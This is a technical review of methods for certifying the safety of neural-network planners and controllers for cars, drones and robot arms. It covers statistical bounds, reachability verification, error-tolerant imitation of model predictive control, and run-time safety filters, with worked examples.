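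Gurgen and colleagues' network scores each maneuver from sensor data, and the machine carries out the highest-scoring one that satisfies this condition. No software checks the chosen funnel against obstacles at run time, so the network has to learn to avoid them. In traffic, such a check would require the other cars' future speeds, which the sensors cannot measure. The resulting guarantee holds for worst-case disturbances but only statistically across scenes.

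### A bound on performance in new scenes

The statistical part comes from PAC-Bayes theory, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". It bounds how much worse a learned system can perform in new scenes than in its training scenes. Gurgen and colleagues apply it to a probability distribution P over networks, from which they draw one network to control the machine. Their bound is

C_new ≤ (√(C_train + R) + √R)²

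C_train is the average cost in the training scenes and C_new the expected cost in new ones, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The regulariser R accounts for the limited evidence:

R = [KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)] / (2N)

N is the number of training scenes, and δ is the permitted probability that an unlucky set of scenes makes the bound false. P₀ is a distribution fixed before training on those scenes. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(P‖P₀) measures how far training has moved P from P₀, so R penalises networks that training has fitted closely to particular scenes.

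With a training cost of 0.05 and R = 0.01, the bound is (√0.06 + √0.01)² ≈ 0.12, more than twice the training cost. Using more scenes lowers the bound considerably. Gurgen and colleagues chose among 40 candidate networks with equal initial probabilities, so the divergence was at most ln 40 ≈ 3.7. With that divergence and δ = 0.01, R = 0.01 corresponds to about 600 scenes. They used 4,000 scenes, so R is at most 0.0016, and the same training cost would give a bound of 0.07.

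The funnels make the bound hold under disturbances. Gurgen and colleagues calculate the training cost from whole funnels, so a maneuver counts as a failure if any part of its funnel touches an obstacle. As long as the wind stays within its limits, the machine stays inside the funnel, so its actual cost cannot exceed the funnel's cost. Majumdar and Veer's earlier *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives* (2020) did not use funnels, so its bound covered new scenes but not worst-case disturbances.

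### Results on a highway and in an obstacle field

In the highway simulation, a car drives at 10 m/s through slower traffic on five lanes and can move left, stay in its lane or move right. The network has 1,043 parameters and receives the relative positions of the five nearest vehicles. Disturbances change the car's velocity by up to 0.5 m/s forwards and 1 m/s sideways. In the drone simulation, a drone must cross a field of 50 cylinders, and a larger network uses a 50 × 50 pixel depth image to choose among seven maneuvers. Both bounds hold with 99% confidence.

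| Planner | Bound on cost | Cost without disturbances | Cost with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, with funnels | 16.23% | 13.77% | 14.44% |
| Highway, without funnels | 16.66% | 15.78% | 17.38% |
| Drone, with funnels | 19.7% | 15.7% | 19.0% |

The planner trained without funnels exceeded its bound as soon as disturbances acted on the car. The planner trained with funnels did better even without disturbances, perhaps because it had learned to leave more room.

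These percentages refer to cost, the share of planned maneuvers that the machine fails to complete before a crash, and not to the collision rate. A car that crashes after eight of ten maneuvers has a cost of 0.2. If all crashes happened at that point, an average cost of 14.4% would mean that 72% of drives ended in a crash. Gurgen and colleagues interpret the highway bound as success in at least 83.77% of new environments, but the bound does not imply this.

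Gurgen and colleagues train the network in still air and calculate the cost of the funnels it chooses there. Wind shifts the drone slightly, which changes its depth image, so the network may choose a different funnel whose cost in that scene was not included in the calculation. They argue that narrow funnels keep the images similar, and the tests support this, but the inequality between the two costs no longer follows from the funnels alone. The bound allows the wind to vary within its limits, but it also assumes that new scenes come from the same distribution as the training scenes, so it does not hold in denser traffic.

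### Why large planners resist verification

A diffusion planner or vision-language model offers far more variety than seven maneuvers, but verification software cannot handle such a network inside a feedback loop. The software has to bound the network's output over a whole set of inputs. A common activation function outputs its input s if s is positive and 0 otherwise. When s can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, verification tools such as CROWN enclose the function between straight lines, for example 0 below and (s + 1)/2 above. At s = 0 the upper line gives 0.5, although the true output is 0. Each neuron whose input can change sign adds some looseness to the bounds, and later layers can amplify it.

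Feedback makes the problem worse, because each step starts from the overestimated set of the step before. The software can also ignore the fact that the correction depends on the state. If the toy car is within 10 cm of the lane centre, its steering command of −0.2y lies between −2 and 2 cm. Software that adds these two ranges as if they were independent calculates that the car can be 12 cm away at the next step, even without wind, when it can be at most 8 cm away. After ten steps, the calculated limit has grown to 62 cm, although the true limit has shrunk to about 1 cm.

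This is why claims about the size of verifiable networks differ so much. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists a benchmark with 138 million parameters, in which the tool has to show that small changes to an image leave its label unchanged after a single pass through a classifier. Another benchmark in the competition tests the stability of a controlled drone and uses a network with 275 parameters. Nath and colleagues put the limit for controllers in a feedback loop at a few hundred neurons. When they tried to verify a planner with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, the calculated sets grew without bound, although the simulated trajectories stayed close together.

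Newer tools have raised this limit but not removed it. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) split a problem into parts by halving the range of a state variable or treating the positive and negative inputs of a neuron separately. The bounds are tighter on each part, and a graphics processor handles many parts at once. On a benchmark with a four-state vehicle, their method took 79 seconds, compared with over an hour for an older tool based on similar enclosures. It certified six of the eight benchmark problems whose safety requirements hold. None of the six tools they compared could certify the other two, one of which was a 12-state quadrotor over 50 steps.

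### Verifying the tracking loop instead

SaGe-MP, a method from Nath and colleagues, verifies the feedback loop around one fixed plan at a time. The fixed plan is a list of numbers, so the planner's parameter count does not affect the verification. The loop contains only the machine's dynamics and a tracking controller, which can be small because it only has to correct local errors.

Nath and colleagues train the tracking controller by simulating the closed loop over several steps and penalising tracking errors and violations of the state and input limits. In most experiments, the controller has two hidden layers of eight neurons each. They use the same controller for many plans, whereas Xu and colleagues trained a separate network for each step of a trajectory. One controller, trained only on plans from a small neural planner, also tracked plans from a vision-language model.

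To verify a plan, the software joins copies of the controller and the dynamics into one long computation, called an unrolled graph. For a plan of 100 steps, the graph applies

x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(e(k)), w(k))

one hundred times, where π is the controller and e(k) contains the differences between the state and the next few points of the plan. The inputs to the graph are the start state, which can lie anywhere in a box, and 100 disturbances, each of which can lie anywhere in W. The plan enters as fixed numbers.

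The software then bounds each later state from below and above by linear functions of all these inputs. The largest value of a linear function over a box is easy to calculate, because it is the value at the centre plus the sum of each half-width times the absolute value of its coefficient. Doing this for every state variable gives a box for each step. If all the boxes lie in the safe set and the last one lies in the goal, the plan is safe for every start state and disturbance sequence considered.

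Because the bounds are computed through the whole graph, they preserve much of how the correction depends on the state. For the toy car, whose controller is linear, they are exact. The gusts have coefficients 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on, which give the same 0.25 m envelope as before. With a neural controller, the bounds are somewhat loose, and splitting the set of start states into smaller boxes tightens them.

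The calculation is slow. For a drone with six state variables moving in a vertical plane, it took 123 seconds on average with the start set divided into four parts. For a quadcopter with 12 state variables flying around a sphere with a radius of 1 m, it took about 2,150 seconds (36 minutes) to compute five seconds of flight, also with four parts.

Simulation is faster but can miss rare failures. The drone test mentioned earlier had seven collisions in a million simulations. At that rate, a set of 100,000 simulations would have no collisions about half the time.

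### Filling the library and choosing from it

SaGe-MP builds its library by repeating a few steps:

1. The planner generates a plan for the given scene.
2. The software discards the plan if it hits an obstacle or misses the goal.
3. Otherwise, it calculates the boxes around the plan under feedback.
4. It stores the plan and its boxes if every box is clear of obstacles and the last one lies in the goal.

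At run time, the planner generates a new plan from the current state. The software finds the stored plan with the smallest sum of squared distances to the new one, and the controller follows that stored plan instead. An error in the new plan can therefore affect only which stored plan the software selects.

A single verified plan would be enough for safety, but the machine would always take the same route. In one test, a diffusion planner sometimes sent a drone above an obstacle and sometimes below it. With only two stored plans, the drone imitated the planner's choices well, and the error fell further as the library of plans grew.

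The certified 100% safety mentioned earlier applies only to the plans that remained after the software discarded the others. The chosen set of start states is also narrow. The planar drone's position can vary by 15 cm in each direction, but its tilt and all its speeds must match the plan exactly. A real drone almost always has a small unplanned speed at the start, so an engineer would need to widen this set before relying on the certificate.

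Selection matters most for a poor planner such as the vision-language model. Its prompt forbade paths through obstacles, but most of its plans were still unsafe with tracking alone. The software could still fill a library from such a planner by sampling until enough plans passed the check. Nath and colleagues also ran the model's plans on a real wheeled robot, once with an instruction to drive over a burger and avoid all other food. The robot stayed inside its calculated boxes. These boxes certify the motion only against obstacles that the engineer has specified, so the robot could still hit one that is missing from the map.

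### How closely the library imitates the planner

Nath and colleagues prove a bound on how many plans they need to sample. Let p be the probability that one draw from the planner lands close to the plan that the planner will later propose. After C independent draws, the probability that the library contains a close match is at least

1 − e^(−pC)

With p = 0.1 and 30 draws, this gives 1 − e⁻³, or 95%; the exact probability of at least one close draw is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 95.8%. How close a stored plan must be to the planner's own plan depends on the Lipschitz constant L of the driven path with respect to the plan. A stored plan within ε/L of the planner's own keeps the driven path within ε of the one the planner's plan would have produced.

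If plans vary in three independent ways, such as the side, distance and timing of a pass, halving the permitted difference divides p by about eight, from 0.1 to 0.0125. A 95% chance of a match then needs 240 draws. Computing their envelopes would take about eight hours for the planar drone, at 123 seconds each, and six days for the 12-state quadcopter, at 2,150 seconds each, unless the computer can process several plans in parallel.

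The theorem also assumes dynamics without disturbances, although the safety certificates include them. Wind can separate two motions even when their plans are close. In the lane example, two cars following references 0.10 m apart can each drift 0.25 m away from each other and end up 0.60 m apart. The result might extend to two motions in exactly the same wind, since one Lipschitz constant could then cover both, but Nath and colleagues do not prove this.

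The theorem also requires that the proposed plan, and every plan close to it, would pass verification. It therefore covers ordinary plans that pass with some margin. If the planner proposes a route through a gap too narrow for the envelope, the library has no nearby match, no matter how many plans it contains, and the machine follows a different route.

### New obstacles and new starting points

The boxes depend on the plan, the controller, the dynamics and the disturbance set, but not on the obstacles. If someone leaves a crate in the robot's way, the software only has to check whether the stored boxes overlap it. Nath and colleagues found that this check took 0.122 seconds for a set of stored envelopes for the planar drone, about a thousandth of the time needed to compute one envelope.

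However, re-checking can only remove plans from the library. If all the stored plans pass on the left of a pillar and the crate blocks that side, no plans remain even though the right side is free. The machine then needs either new envelopes, which take minutes to compute, or a safe way to stop. An engineer can reduce this risk by storing some plans that the planner would rarely choose.

Start states are harder to cover. Nath and colleagues divide the set of start positions into a grid, generate a plan from the centre of each cell and verify it for the whole cell. With ten cells along each of two position axes, this takes 100 envelopes, or about three and a half hours at 123 seconds each. Adding the planar drone's tilt and speeds to the grid would take a million envelopes and almost four years. Nath and colleagues suggest refining the grid only where needed, which would help, but the number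 of cells still grows quickly with the number of state variables.

Faster calculations make larger libraries practical. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) represent each set as a linear function of the uncertain inputs plus a remainder interval, and pass this form back and forth between the controller and the dynamics. This preserves the link between state and correction, and the representation's fixed size suits graphics processors. Their software computed reachable sets for a 12-state quadrotor in 0.14 seconds and for a group of six, with 72 state variables, in 0.20 seconds. The group test covered only two seconds of flight, in 100 steps of 0.02 seconds, so the times are not directly comparable with those of Nath and colleagues. At such speeds, a planner can also verify new plans while the machine is moving.

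Shen and Chou also penalise wide reachable sets when they train the controller, which makes the sets much tighter but slightly reduces tracking accuracy. Long flights are still difficult to bound. When the horizon was five times longer, the sets grew without bound in 42% of the tests with a neural controller, and splitting the start set reduced this to 24%. In the remaining tests with splitting, the calculated sets typically had about six times the volume found by dense sampling.

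A library can also describe a continuous family of maneuvers instead of a finite list. *Guaranteed Reach-Avoid for Black-Box Systems through Narrow Gaps via Neural Network Reachability* (Chung, Jung and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to predict a robot's whole trajectory from a few parameters, such as the target position given to its controller. The network is piecewise linear, so within each region of parameters the software can calculate backwards from the goal to find the parameters that reach it. If the predicted final position is 2q + 1 metres for a parameter q, the goal is between 5 and 6 m, and the prediction may be wrong by up to 0.2 m, then every q from 2.1 to 2.4 is certain to reach the goal. The software also enlarges the obstacles by the prediction error and removes the parameters that could lead to a collision.

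This calculation needs the obstacles and the goal only at run time, and it returns all the safe combinations of start position and parameters that it finds. Chung and colleagues used it to park a drifting model car in a narrow space and to steer a boat through large disturbances. They take the largest prediction error among sampled runs and assume no other run will exceed it. The guarantee therefore depends on how well those samples cover the maneuvers the robot will later perform and the disturbances it will meet.

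## Treating the network's own error as a disturbance

Engineers can also let a network drive the machine directly and treat its error as another disturbance. They design a robust controller that keeps the machine safe even if every command is wrong by up to ε. They then train a network to imitate this controller and show that the network's commands differ from the controller's by at most ε. The network's error is then within the bounds assumed in the design, so the controller's safety guarantee also applies to the network.

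The main reason for doing this is speed, because a small network runs much faster than the model predictive controller it usually imitates. The method requires an original controller that can supply the right command for every state the network will operate in. A planner trained on recordings of human drivers has no such controller, so its ε is undefined.

### From a wrong command to a wider envelope

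Suppose the correct command is u and the network outputs u + e, with ‖e‖ ≤ ε. If L_u is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics with respect to the input, then

‖f(x, u + e) − f(x, u)‖ ≤ L_u ε

A wrong command therefore shifts the next state by at most L_u ε, as would a gust with the same bound. If there is also wind, the two bounds add.

Over several steps, the shifts accumulate. Let r(n) be the largest possible distance between the actual state and the predicted one after n steps, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics with respect to the state. Each step multiplies the existing distance by at most L and adds a new shift:

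r(n+1) ≤ L r(n) + L_u ε

Starting from r(0) = 0, this gives

r(n) ≤ (1 + L + … + Lⁿ⁻¹) L_u ε = L_u ε (Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1)

With L = 1.1, L_u = 0.5 and ε = 0.02, each wrong command shifts the state by at most 0.01. The bound is 0.57 after 20 steps and 4.4 after 40. If feedback instead multiplies distances by 0.8 at each step, the bound never exceeds 0.01/(1 − 0.8) = 0.05.

In the lane example, an error of up to 0.01 m per step in the network's steering would widen the envelope from 0.25 to 0.30 m, and an error of 0.13 m per step would widen it enough to fill the lane.

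*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) uses the bound without feedback. In one example, a drone moves vertically, with L = 1.05 and a permitted thrust error of 3 N. For the last steps of a 30-step prediction, the controller has to cut the permitted range of altitudes by 31% and the range of speeds by 37%, and a longer prediction would require larger cuts.

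Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, limit this growth by assuming that some feedback law can make nearby trajectories converge. The law is needed only to calculate how much to tighten the constraints. In their example, a chemical reactor with two state variables, the distances between trajectories shrink by only 0.4% per step. With a permitted error of 0.0051 in a coolant flow that ranges from 0 to 2, the constraints still tighten by only about 27% over a 180-step prediction. An earlier method based on Lipschitz constants would have allowed an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹, which no training could achieve.

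### Testing the error on whole runs

The engineer still has to show that the trained network's error stays below ε. Hertneck and colleagues do this by simulating the system from random starting states under the network's control and comparing each command with the one the original controller would have given. A run passes if the error stays below ε at every step until the system reaches a small region around its target, where a simple controller can take over.

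Hoeffding's inequality then limits how far the pass rate in the test can be from the true pass rate. For a margin m and a permitted probability δ that the statement is wrong, the required number of runs is

p = ln(2/δ) / (2m²)

A margin of 1% at 99% confidence (m = δ = 0.01) takes about 26,500 runs. Hertneck and colleagues used 34,980, of which 99.87% passed. With that many runs, the margin is 0.87 percentage points, so the true pass rate is at least 99%, with 99% confidence.

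The confidence percentage accounts for the chance that the test happened to draw unusually easy starting states. The pass rate is the share of starting states, drawn from the same distribution as in the test, from which the network stays within its error limit for the whole run, rather than for a single step. The simulated reactor has no random disturbances, so a given starting state always leads to the same run. A machine that begins every job in a failing state therefore exceeds the limit on every job. Those runs may still be safe, because staying within the error limit is sufficient for safety but not necessary.

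Hoeffding's inequality also gives a looser bound than necessary when failures are rare. An exact binomial calculation on the same 34,980 runs would support a pass rate of about 99.8%.

Repeated testing weakens the result because each check gives the network another chance to pass by luck. If the network does not pass, Hertneck and colleagues add more runs and check again, and eventually retrain it, but Hoeffding's inequality applies to a number of runs fixed in advance. An engineer who allows for up to ten checks can correct for this by dividing δ by ten, which raises the number of runs needed for a 1% margin to about 38,000.

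The procedure took about 500 hours on a quad-core computer, including computing 1.6 million training examples. The network needed 3 ms per command, compared with 0.71 s for the original controller. *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023) reviews such methods and describes several later ones that rely on the same inequality.

### The robot arm

Nubert, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator*, applied the method to a real robot arm. They split the disturbance bound into one part for the difference between the model and the real arm and another for the network's error. They also compared the next states produced by the two commands, rather than the commands themselves. This is less strict because an error in the command counts only as far as it changes the motion.

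In thousands of runs, the original controller never brought the arm close to an obstacle, but it took so long to compute that it could issue a new command only every 0.4 s. The network took about 1 ms, so it could issue a command every 0.04 s and follow a moving target more closely. It had about five million parameters and learned from about 50 million examples. Its 11 inputs were the angles and speeds of four joints and the three coordinates of the target. To make learning easier, Nubert and colleagues dropped the external obstacles from this version and kept only the constraint that stops the arm from hitting itself.

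The network met the required error limit at only about 90% of the sampled points, and the guarantee holds only if every point in a run does. If failures were independent, only 7% of one-second runs (25 commands) would pass. The only failures Nubert and colleagues saw in their experiments with the network were commands that sometimes exceeded the acceleration limit, mainly because of sensor noise and a high feedback gain. They leave a statistical guarantee for the arm to future work.

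### Covering the state space with examples

Alsmeier and colleagues replace the random test with a condition on the training data. Let x* be the training example closest to the current state x. The difference between the two controllers at x has three sources: the original command can change between x* and x, the network's command can change too, and the network may already be slightly wrong at x*. The error is therefore at most ε if

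(L_c + L_N) ‖x − x*‖ + ε_D ≤ ε

Here L_c and L_N are the Lipschitz constants of the original controller and the network, and ε_D is the largest error on the training data. Every state must then have a training example within a distance of

s = (ε − ε_D)/(L_c + L_N)

The main example is a simulated chemical reactor with four concentrations as its state. The permitted error is 0.05, or 10% of the input range, and the design allows an error of 0.01 on the training data. These values, with L_c = 3.15 and L_N = 3.5, give a distance s of 0.006, and covering the relevant states took 6.4 million examples. The original controller takes 21 ms per example on average, so computing them one after another takes about 37 hours. In 100 test runs with 16,000 commands, the largest error was 0.0009, far below the permitted 0.05, and no run violated a constraint. The network was about 35 times as fast as the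 original controller.

A controller that reacts more sharply needs denser data. The vertical drone has only two state variables, but its data had to contain 1.2 million examples because its original controller has a Lipschitz constant of about 20.

The Lipschitz constant is known more reliably for the network than for the original controller. Alsmeier and colleagues limit the network's weights during training, which gives a proven upper bound on its constant. They estimate the original controller's constant, L_c, from 10,000 sampled states, so the true value could be higher if the controller is steeper somewhere between the samples. The network's error on the training data was only 0.0014, below the permitted 0.01, so the condition still holds for any L_c up to about 4.6.

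The proof also requires x and x* to lie in a region where the original controller varies smoothly. These regions can have any shape, and dense data alone does not ensure that each one contains a suitable example. Alsmeier and colleagues say the spacing has to be tuned heuristically for this reason. Their certificate therefore replaces the statistical test with assumptions that are only partly checked.

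### Learning the plan and the correction together

The methods above copy a controller that plans and corrects in a single optimisation. LAG-ROS, the method in Tsukamoto and Chung's *Learning-based Robust Motion Planning with Guaranteed Stability* (2021), starts from a separate planner and tracking controller. It trains one network to output the corrected command directly from the robot's state, what it observes nearby and the time. The robot does not have to compute a reference trajectory while moving, although the proof still uses one.

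The guarantee uses a contraction tube. Where the tube formula had the largest disturbance d, it now has d plus the effect of the learning error:

ρ = ((bε + d)/λ) √(m₂/m₁)

The constant b limits how strongly an input affects the state's rate of change. Tsukamoto and Chung compare this with a network that learns only the planned inputs, without the corrections. Its error bound is

((bε + d)/L) (eᴸᵗ − 1)

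which is the continuous-time version of the growth without feedback.

In simulations of a pole balanced on a moving cart, the network trained on planned inputs succeeded in 40% of 50 runs, while LAG-ROS and the original tracking controller succeeded in all of them. LAG-ROS took 0.03 s per command, compared with 0.1 s for the original. LAG-ROS's average tracking error stayed inside the calculated tube, whereas the other network's error kept growing. The success criterion is lenient, since the state only had to come within the tube's radius of the target. That radius approaches 3.15 in a norm that mixes metres, radians and speeds, so a run could count as successful with the pole tilted by 90°.

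In another simulation, several robots had to reach their targets without hitting obstacles or each other, and each could observe only what was within 2 m. LAG-ROS succeeded in more than 90% of runs at every disturbance level tested. A planner that recomputed its route online with the same local information succeeded in fewer than half. A central planner with full information took 19 minutes per solution, while LAG-ROS took 0.05 s but used up to 1.64 times as much control effort.

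These runs provide little evidence about the guarantee, however. Tsukamoto and Chung designed the robots' tube with a radius of 0.125 and λ = 0.3. By their formula, this tube covers a combined disturbance of at most 0.0375, but the disturbances in their illustrated example reached 0.4. The high success rate is evidence that the network is robust in practice to disturbances well beyond those the theorem covers.

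The learning error is also known only from tests. Tsukamoto and Chung set a target of ε = 0.01, trained on 50,000 examples and checked the error on a test set. Limited observations can make the target unreachable. If two scenes look the same to a robot but require commands that differ by 0.10, any network has an error of at least 0.05 in one of them.

### Comparing a trained network with a trusted model

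*Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati and Aouf, 2026) covers the case where a network is already trained and nobody designed a robust controller to tolerate its errors. It bounds how far the network-controlled machine can deviate from a trusted linear reference model that has a conventional controller and starts in the same state as the machine.

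Let π be the network, π* the conventional controller, x the machine's state and x̂ the reference model's state. The difference between their commands splits into two parts:

π(x) − π*(x̂) = [π(x̂) − π*(x̂)] + [π(x) − π(x̂)]

The first bracket is the training error, evaluated along the reference motion. The second is the network's reaction to the deviation x − x̂, which Zenati and Aouf express through the network's derivatives. They describe the remaining nonlinear effects by integral quadratic constraints, which are inequalities between the input and output of a component that is not known exactly. For a swinging arm, for instance, the difference between the angle θ and sin θ lies between 0 and 0.364θ for angles from 0 to 90°. A convex optimisation then finds a gain γ such that

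‖y − ŷ‖ < γ ‖η‖

The machine's output is y, the model's output is ŷ, and η contains the reference signal and the model's state. The size ‖·‖ of a signal is the square root of the integral of its squared value over time. A second theorem bounds the largest deviation at any moment by σ‖η‖, where σ is a different gain.

Collision avoidance needs the second theorem. A deviation of 1 radian that lasts a hundredth of a second has a size of only 0.1 in the integrated sense, but it can still put an arm into an obstacle. For their first example, a single-link arm with a 13-neuron network, Zenati and Aouf report γ = 0.040 and use it to draw an envelope around the angle at each moment, which the first theorem does not justify. The bound γ‖η‖ also widens with time, because ‖η‖ keeps growing while the arm holds a position. At 0.5 radians, the bound is 0.09 after 10 seconds and 0.28 after 100.

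The reported gain is also doubtful because the derivatives printed in the paper imply an unstable loop. According to them, the network's torque near the rest position pushes the arm away more strongly than gravity pulls it back. Yet the simulated arm follows its reference well, so either the printed derivatives or the analysis based on them must contain an error.

The second example is a lander descending to the surface of Mars. The calculated gains are 10 to 20% for the three position coordinates and 1 to 2.5% for the velocities. Zenati and Aouf show one successful and one failed landing. Both stay inside the calculated region, so staying inside it does not guarantee a safe landing.

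### When there are too many states to cover

The main objection to these methods is that a network can hardly be accurate everywhere when the state has many dimensions. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that the data needed for their certificate grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If their reactor had eight state variables instead of four, the certificate would need about 4 × 10¹³ examples at the same density along each variable. Calculating them at 21 ms each would take one computer 27,000 years.

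The number of runs a random test needs does not depend on the dimension. A 1% margin takes 26,500 runs whether the machine has two state variables or two hundred. But the test measures the network's accuracy without improving it, as the robot arm showed.

The network has to be accurate only where the machine can go. Tsukamoto and Chung prove that their bound still holds if the learning error stays below ε inside the tube around each reference trajectory. The machine starts inside the tube and cannot leave, because it would first have to exceed the bound, which holds as long as the machine is inside. They therefore draw training examples only from the tubes. This leaves a much smaller volume to cover, but the tubes still have as many dimensions as the state, and every possible scene adds more tubes.

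Engineers can also test the outcome directly instead of comparing the network with an original controller. *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees* (2020) checks whether simulated runs are stable and satisfy the constraints, and applies Hoeffding's inequality to the results. A network can pass even if its commands differ greatly from those of any existing controller. The paper's score averages the two criteria, so a stable run that violates a constraint counts as half a success. A score of 99% could therefore mean that 2% of runs violate a constraint. Counting a run as successful only if it meets both criteria would avoid this.

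More data cannot solve the problem if the original controller's commands jump. Suppose it steers 0.10 m to the left around a parked van from some positions and 0.10 m to the right from positions right next to them. A continuous network has to pass through the values in between, so its error reaches at least 0.10 m somewhere near the switch. In the lane example, the envelope fills the lane when the error reaches 0.13 m, so the jump would use up most of that allowance. An engineer can avoid the jump by choosing the side in advance and training a separate network for each side. Otherwise, software has to detect the bad commands at run time and replace them.

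## Checking each plan at run time and keeping a safe fallback

Software can catch a bad plan without any bound on the network's error. Before the machine carries out a plan, the software simulates it and checks that it ends in a state where the machine can remain safe indefinitely. If the plan fails the check, the machine continues with the last plan that passed. This works however badly the network is trained, because the machine carries out only plans that have passed the check.

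### Why one safe plan leads to the next

Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s towards a stopped truck 40 m ahead. Full braking at 8 m/s² stops the car in 25 m, but the network's plan is to keep driving. Every tenth of a second, the software checks whether the car could drive on for one more step and then brake fully. The first step leaves 38 m, which is enough, so the car drives on. After seven steps it is 26 m from the truck. An eighth step would leave only 24 m, so the check fails. The car then begins the braking maneuver that the software verified one step earlier and stops 1 m from the truck.

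Standing still is the *terminal set* in this example: a set of safe states in which a known controller can keep the machine forever. As in model predictive control, every accepted plan has to end there. The check is *recursively feasible* if the existence of a valid plan at one step ensures that a valid plan exists at the next, and therefore at every later step. For plans of N inputs, the proof is an induction:

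1. At the start, the machine has a valid plan. A parked car, for instance, can stay parked.
2. Suppose that it has a valid plan at step k, meaning N inputs that lead only through safe states and end in the terminal set.
3. The machine applies the first input. If the model is exact, the machine reaches the next state in the plan, and the remaining N − 1 inputs still lead safely to the terminal set.
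4. The terminal set's controller supplies one more input, which keeps the machine in the set. Together these inputs form a valid plan for step k + 1.
5. The software replaces this plan with the network's new one only if the new one is valid too. Either way, the machine has a valid plan at step k + 1, and the argument repeats.

The proof does not depend on the network, and a late output does no harm because the machine can follow the stored plan in the meantime. But the model has to be accurate, and the stored plan has to stay valid. A pedestrian who steps into the braking path can invalidate the plan, so the check has to allow in advance for the space that people and vehicles may occupy.

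### A network that outputs the whole input sequence

Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, apply this argument to networks that imitate a model predictive controller. Such networks usually output only the next input. Here the network outputs all N inputs of the controller's plan, which gives the software something to check. At every step, the algorithm does the following:

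1. It measures the state and runs the network once.
2. It simulates the network's input sequence and tests whether every state and input is within its limits and the last state lies in the terminal set.
3. If the sequence passes, the algorithm compares its cost with that of the stored sequence and keeps the cheaper one. Otherwise it keeps the stored sequence.
4. It applies the first input of the chosen sequence.
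5. It removes that input, adds one from the terminal controller at the end, and stores the result for the next step.

The cost comparison ensures that the machine makes progress toward its target, because the cost falls at every step until the machine gets there. Safety doesn't depend on this comparison. Hose and colleagues note that any sequence that passes the second step is safe to apply.

They tested the method in simulation on a chemical reactor with two state variables and a quadcopter with ten, flying near a wall. The network and the check together took 0.08 ms per step for the reactor and 0.21 ms for the quadcopter. Solving the original optimisation problem took thousands of times longer, at least 430 ms for the reactor and 1,592 ms for the quadcopter, which needs a new command every 100 ms. Part of this gap comes from the strict terminal constraint and from starting the solver without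 a good first guess. But even a single solver iteration, which is not guaranteed to produce a safe plan, took about ten times as long as the network and check.

| | Reactor | Quadcopter |
|---|---|---|
| Safe runs, network alone | 99.9% | 84.8% |
| Safe runs, with check and fallback | 100% | 100% |
| Steps that used the stored sequence | 48.8% | 8.2% |

The reactor often used the fallback, but rarely because the network's new sequence was unsafe. The new sequence had a higher cost than the stored one in 99.9% of those cases and violated a state constraint in only 0.2%, or about one in a thousand of all steps. For the quadcopter, 72.5% of the rejected sequences violated a state constraint. In one run, the quadcopter flew into the wall when the network controlled it alone. With the check, three steps of the stored sequence were enough to avoid the wall.

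The quadcopter's network was far less accurate than the methods in the previous section require. It learned from 9.6 million examples, which took about 4,100 processor-core hours to compute, but only 72% of the sequences it produced from new starting states were valid. A more accurate network would trigger the fallback less often, but the safety guarantee would be the same.

### What disturbances change

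The theorem assumes that the next state is exactly f(x, u), without external disturbances. Hose and colleagues train their networks on the solutions of a robust controller, but its safety margin covers only errors in the inputs and is meant to help more of the network's sequences pass the check. They leave differences between the model and the real machine to future work.

A single gust can break the third step of the proof. In the lane example, the car's centre may move 0.9 m to either side, so a plan that passes 0.88 m from the lane centre is valid without wind. A gust that pushes the car another 0.05 m outward puts its centre at 0.93 m, and the car leaves its lane. Replaying stored inputs does not correct this error, which grows with every further gust from the same side.

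A robust version stores a reference trajectory instead of a list of inputs, and the tracking controller follows it. The reference must stay within the tightened range of 0.65 m, its planned steering must leave room for corrections, and the terminal set must allow for the envelope. In the third step of the proof, the car then only has to stay in the envelope around the planned state, rather than reach that state exactly. The rest of the reference is unchanged, so it remains valid. A new plan can replace the reference if the car also lies inside the new plan's envelope.

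The same margin applies to braking. If disturbances can carry the car 2 m beyond its planned stopping point, the check must require 27 m of free road instead of 25 m. The car in the first example would then start braking one step earlier, 28 m from the truck.

### Searching for the nearest safe plan

The check by Hose and colleagues accepts or rejects a plan but cannot repair it. A *predictive safety filter* looks for a safe alternative close to what the network requested. In the version by Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, the learned controller supplies only the next input, u_L. At every step, an optimiser looks for a full plan that minimises

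‖u_L − u(0)‖

where u(0) is the plan's first input. All states and inputs in the plan must be within their limits, and the last state must lie in the terminal set. If u_L can begin such a plan, the filter leaves it unchanged.

At 26 m from the truck, this filter would brake at about 4 m/s² for the next tenth of a second, which is the smallest change that still lets the car stop in time. The car would then have to brake at the full 8 m/s². The difference from braking fully straight away is small here, but it would be larger if the optimiser could also steer around the truck.

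When the optimiser finds no full-length plan, the filter looks for one that is a step shorter. If the model is exact, such a plan must exist, because the rest of the previous plan is one. If this continues until no steps are left, the machine has reached the terminal set and the terminal controller takes over.

The search makes the filter slower than a simple check. Hose and colleagues point out that the optimisation isn't guaranteed to finish within a set time for nonlinear systems, so the vehicle still needs a stored plan to follow when the solver is late.

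Wabersich and Zeilinger also handle models learned from data, whose accuracy varies across the state space. They surround the plan with a tube that grows over the prediction, tighten the constraints to match, and exclude plans that pass through regions where the model is too uncertain. This guarantees, with a chosen probability, that the machine satisfies its constraints throughout its operation.

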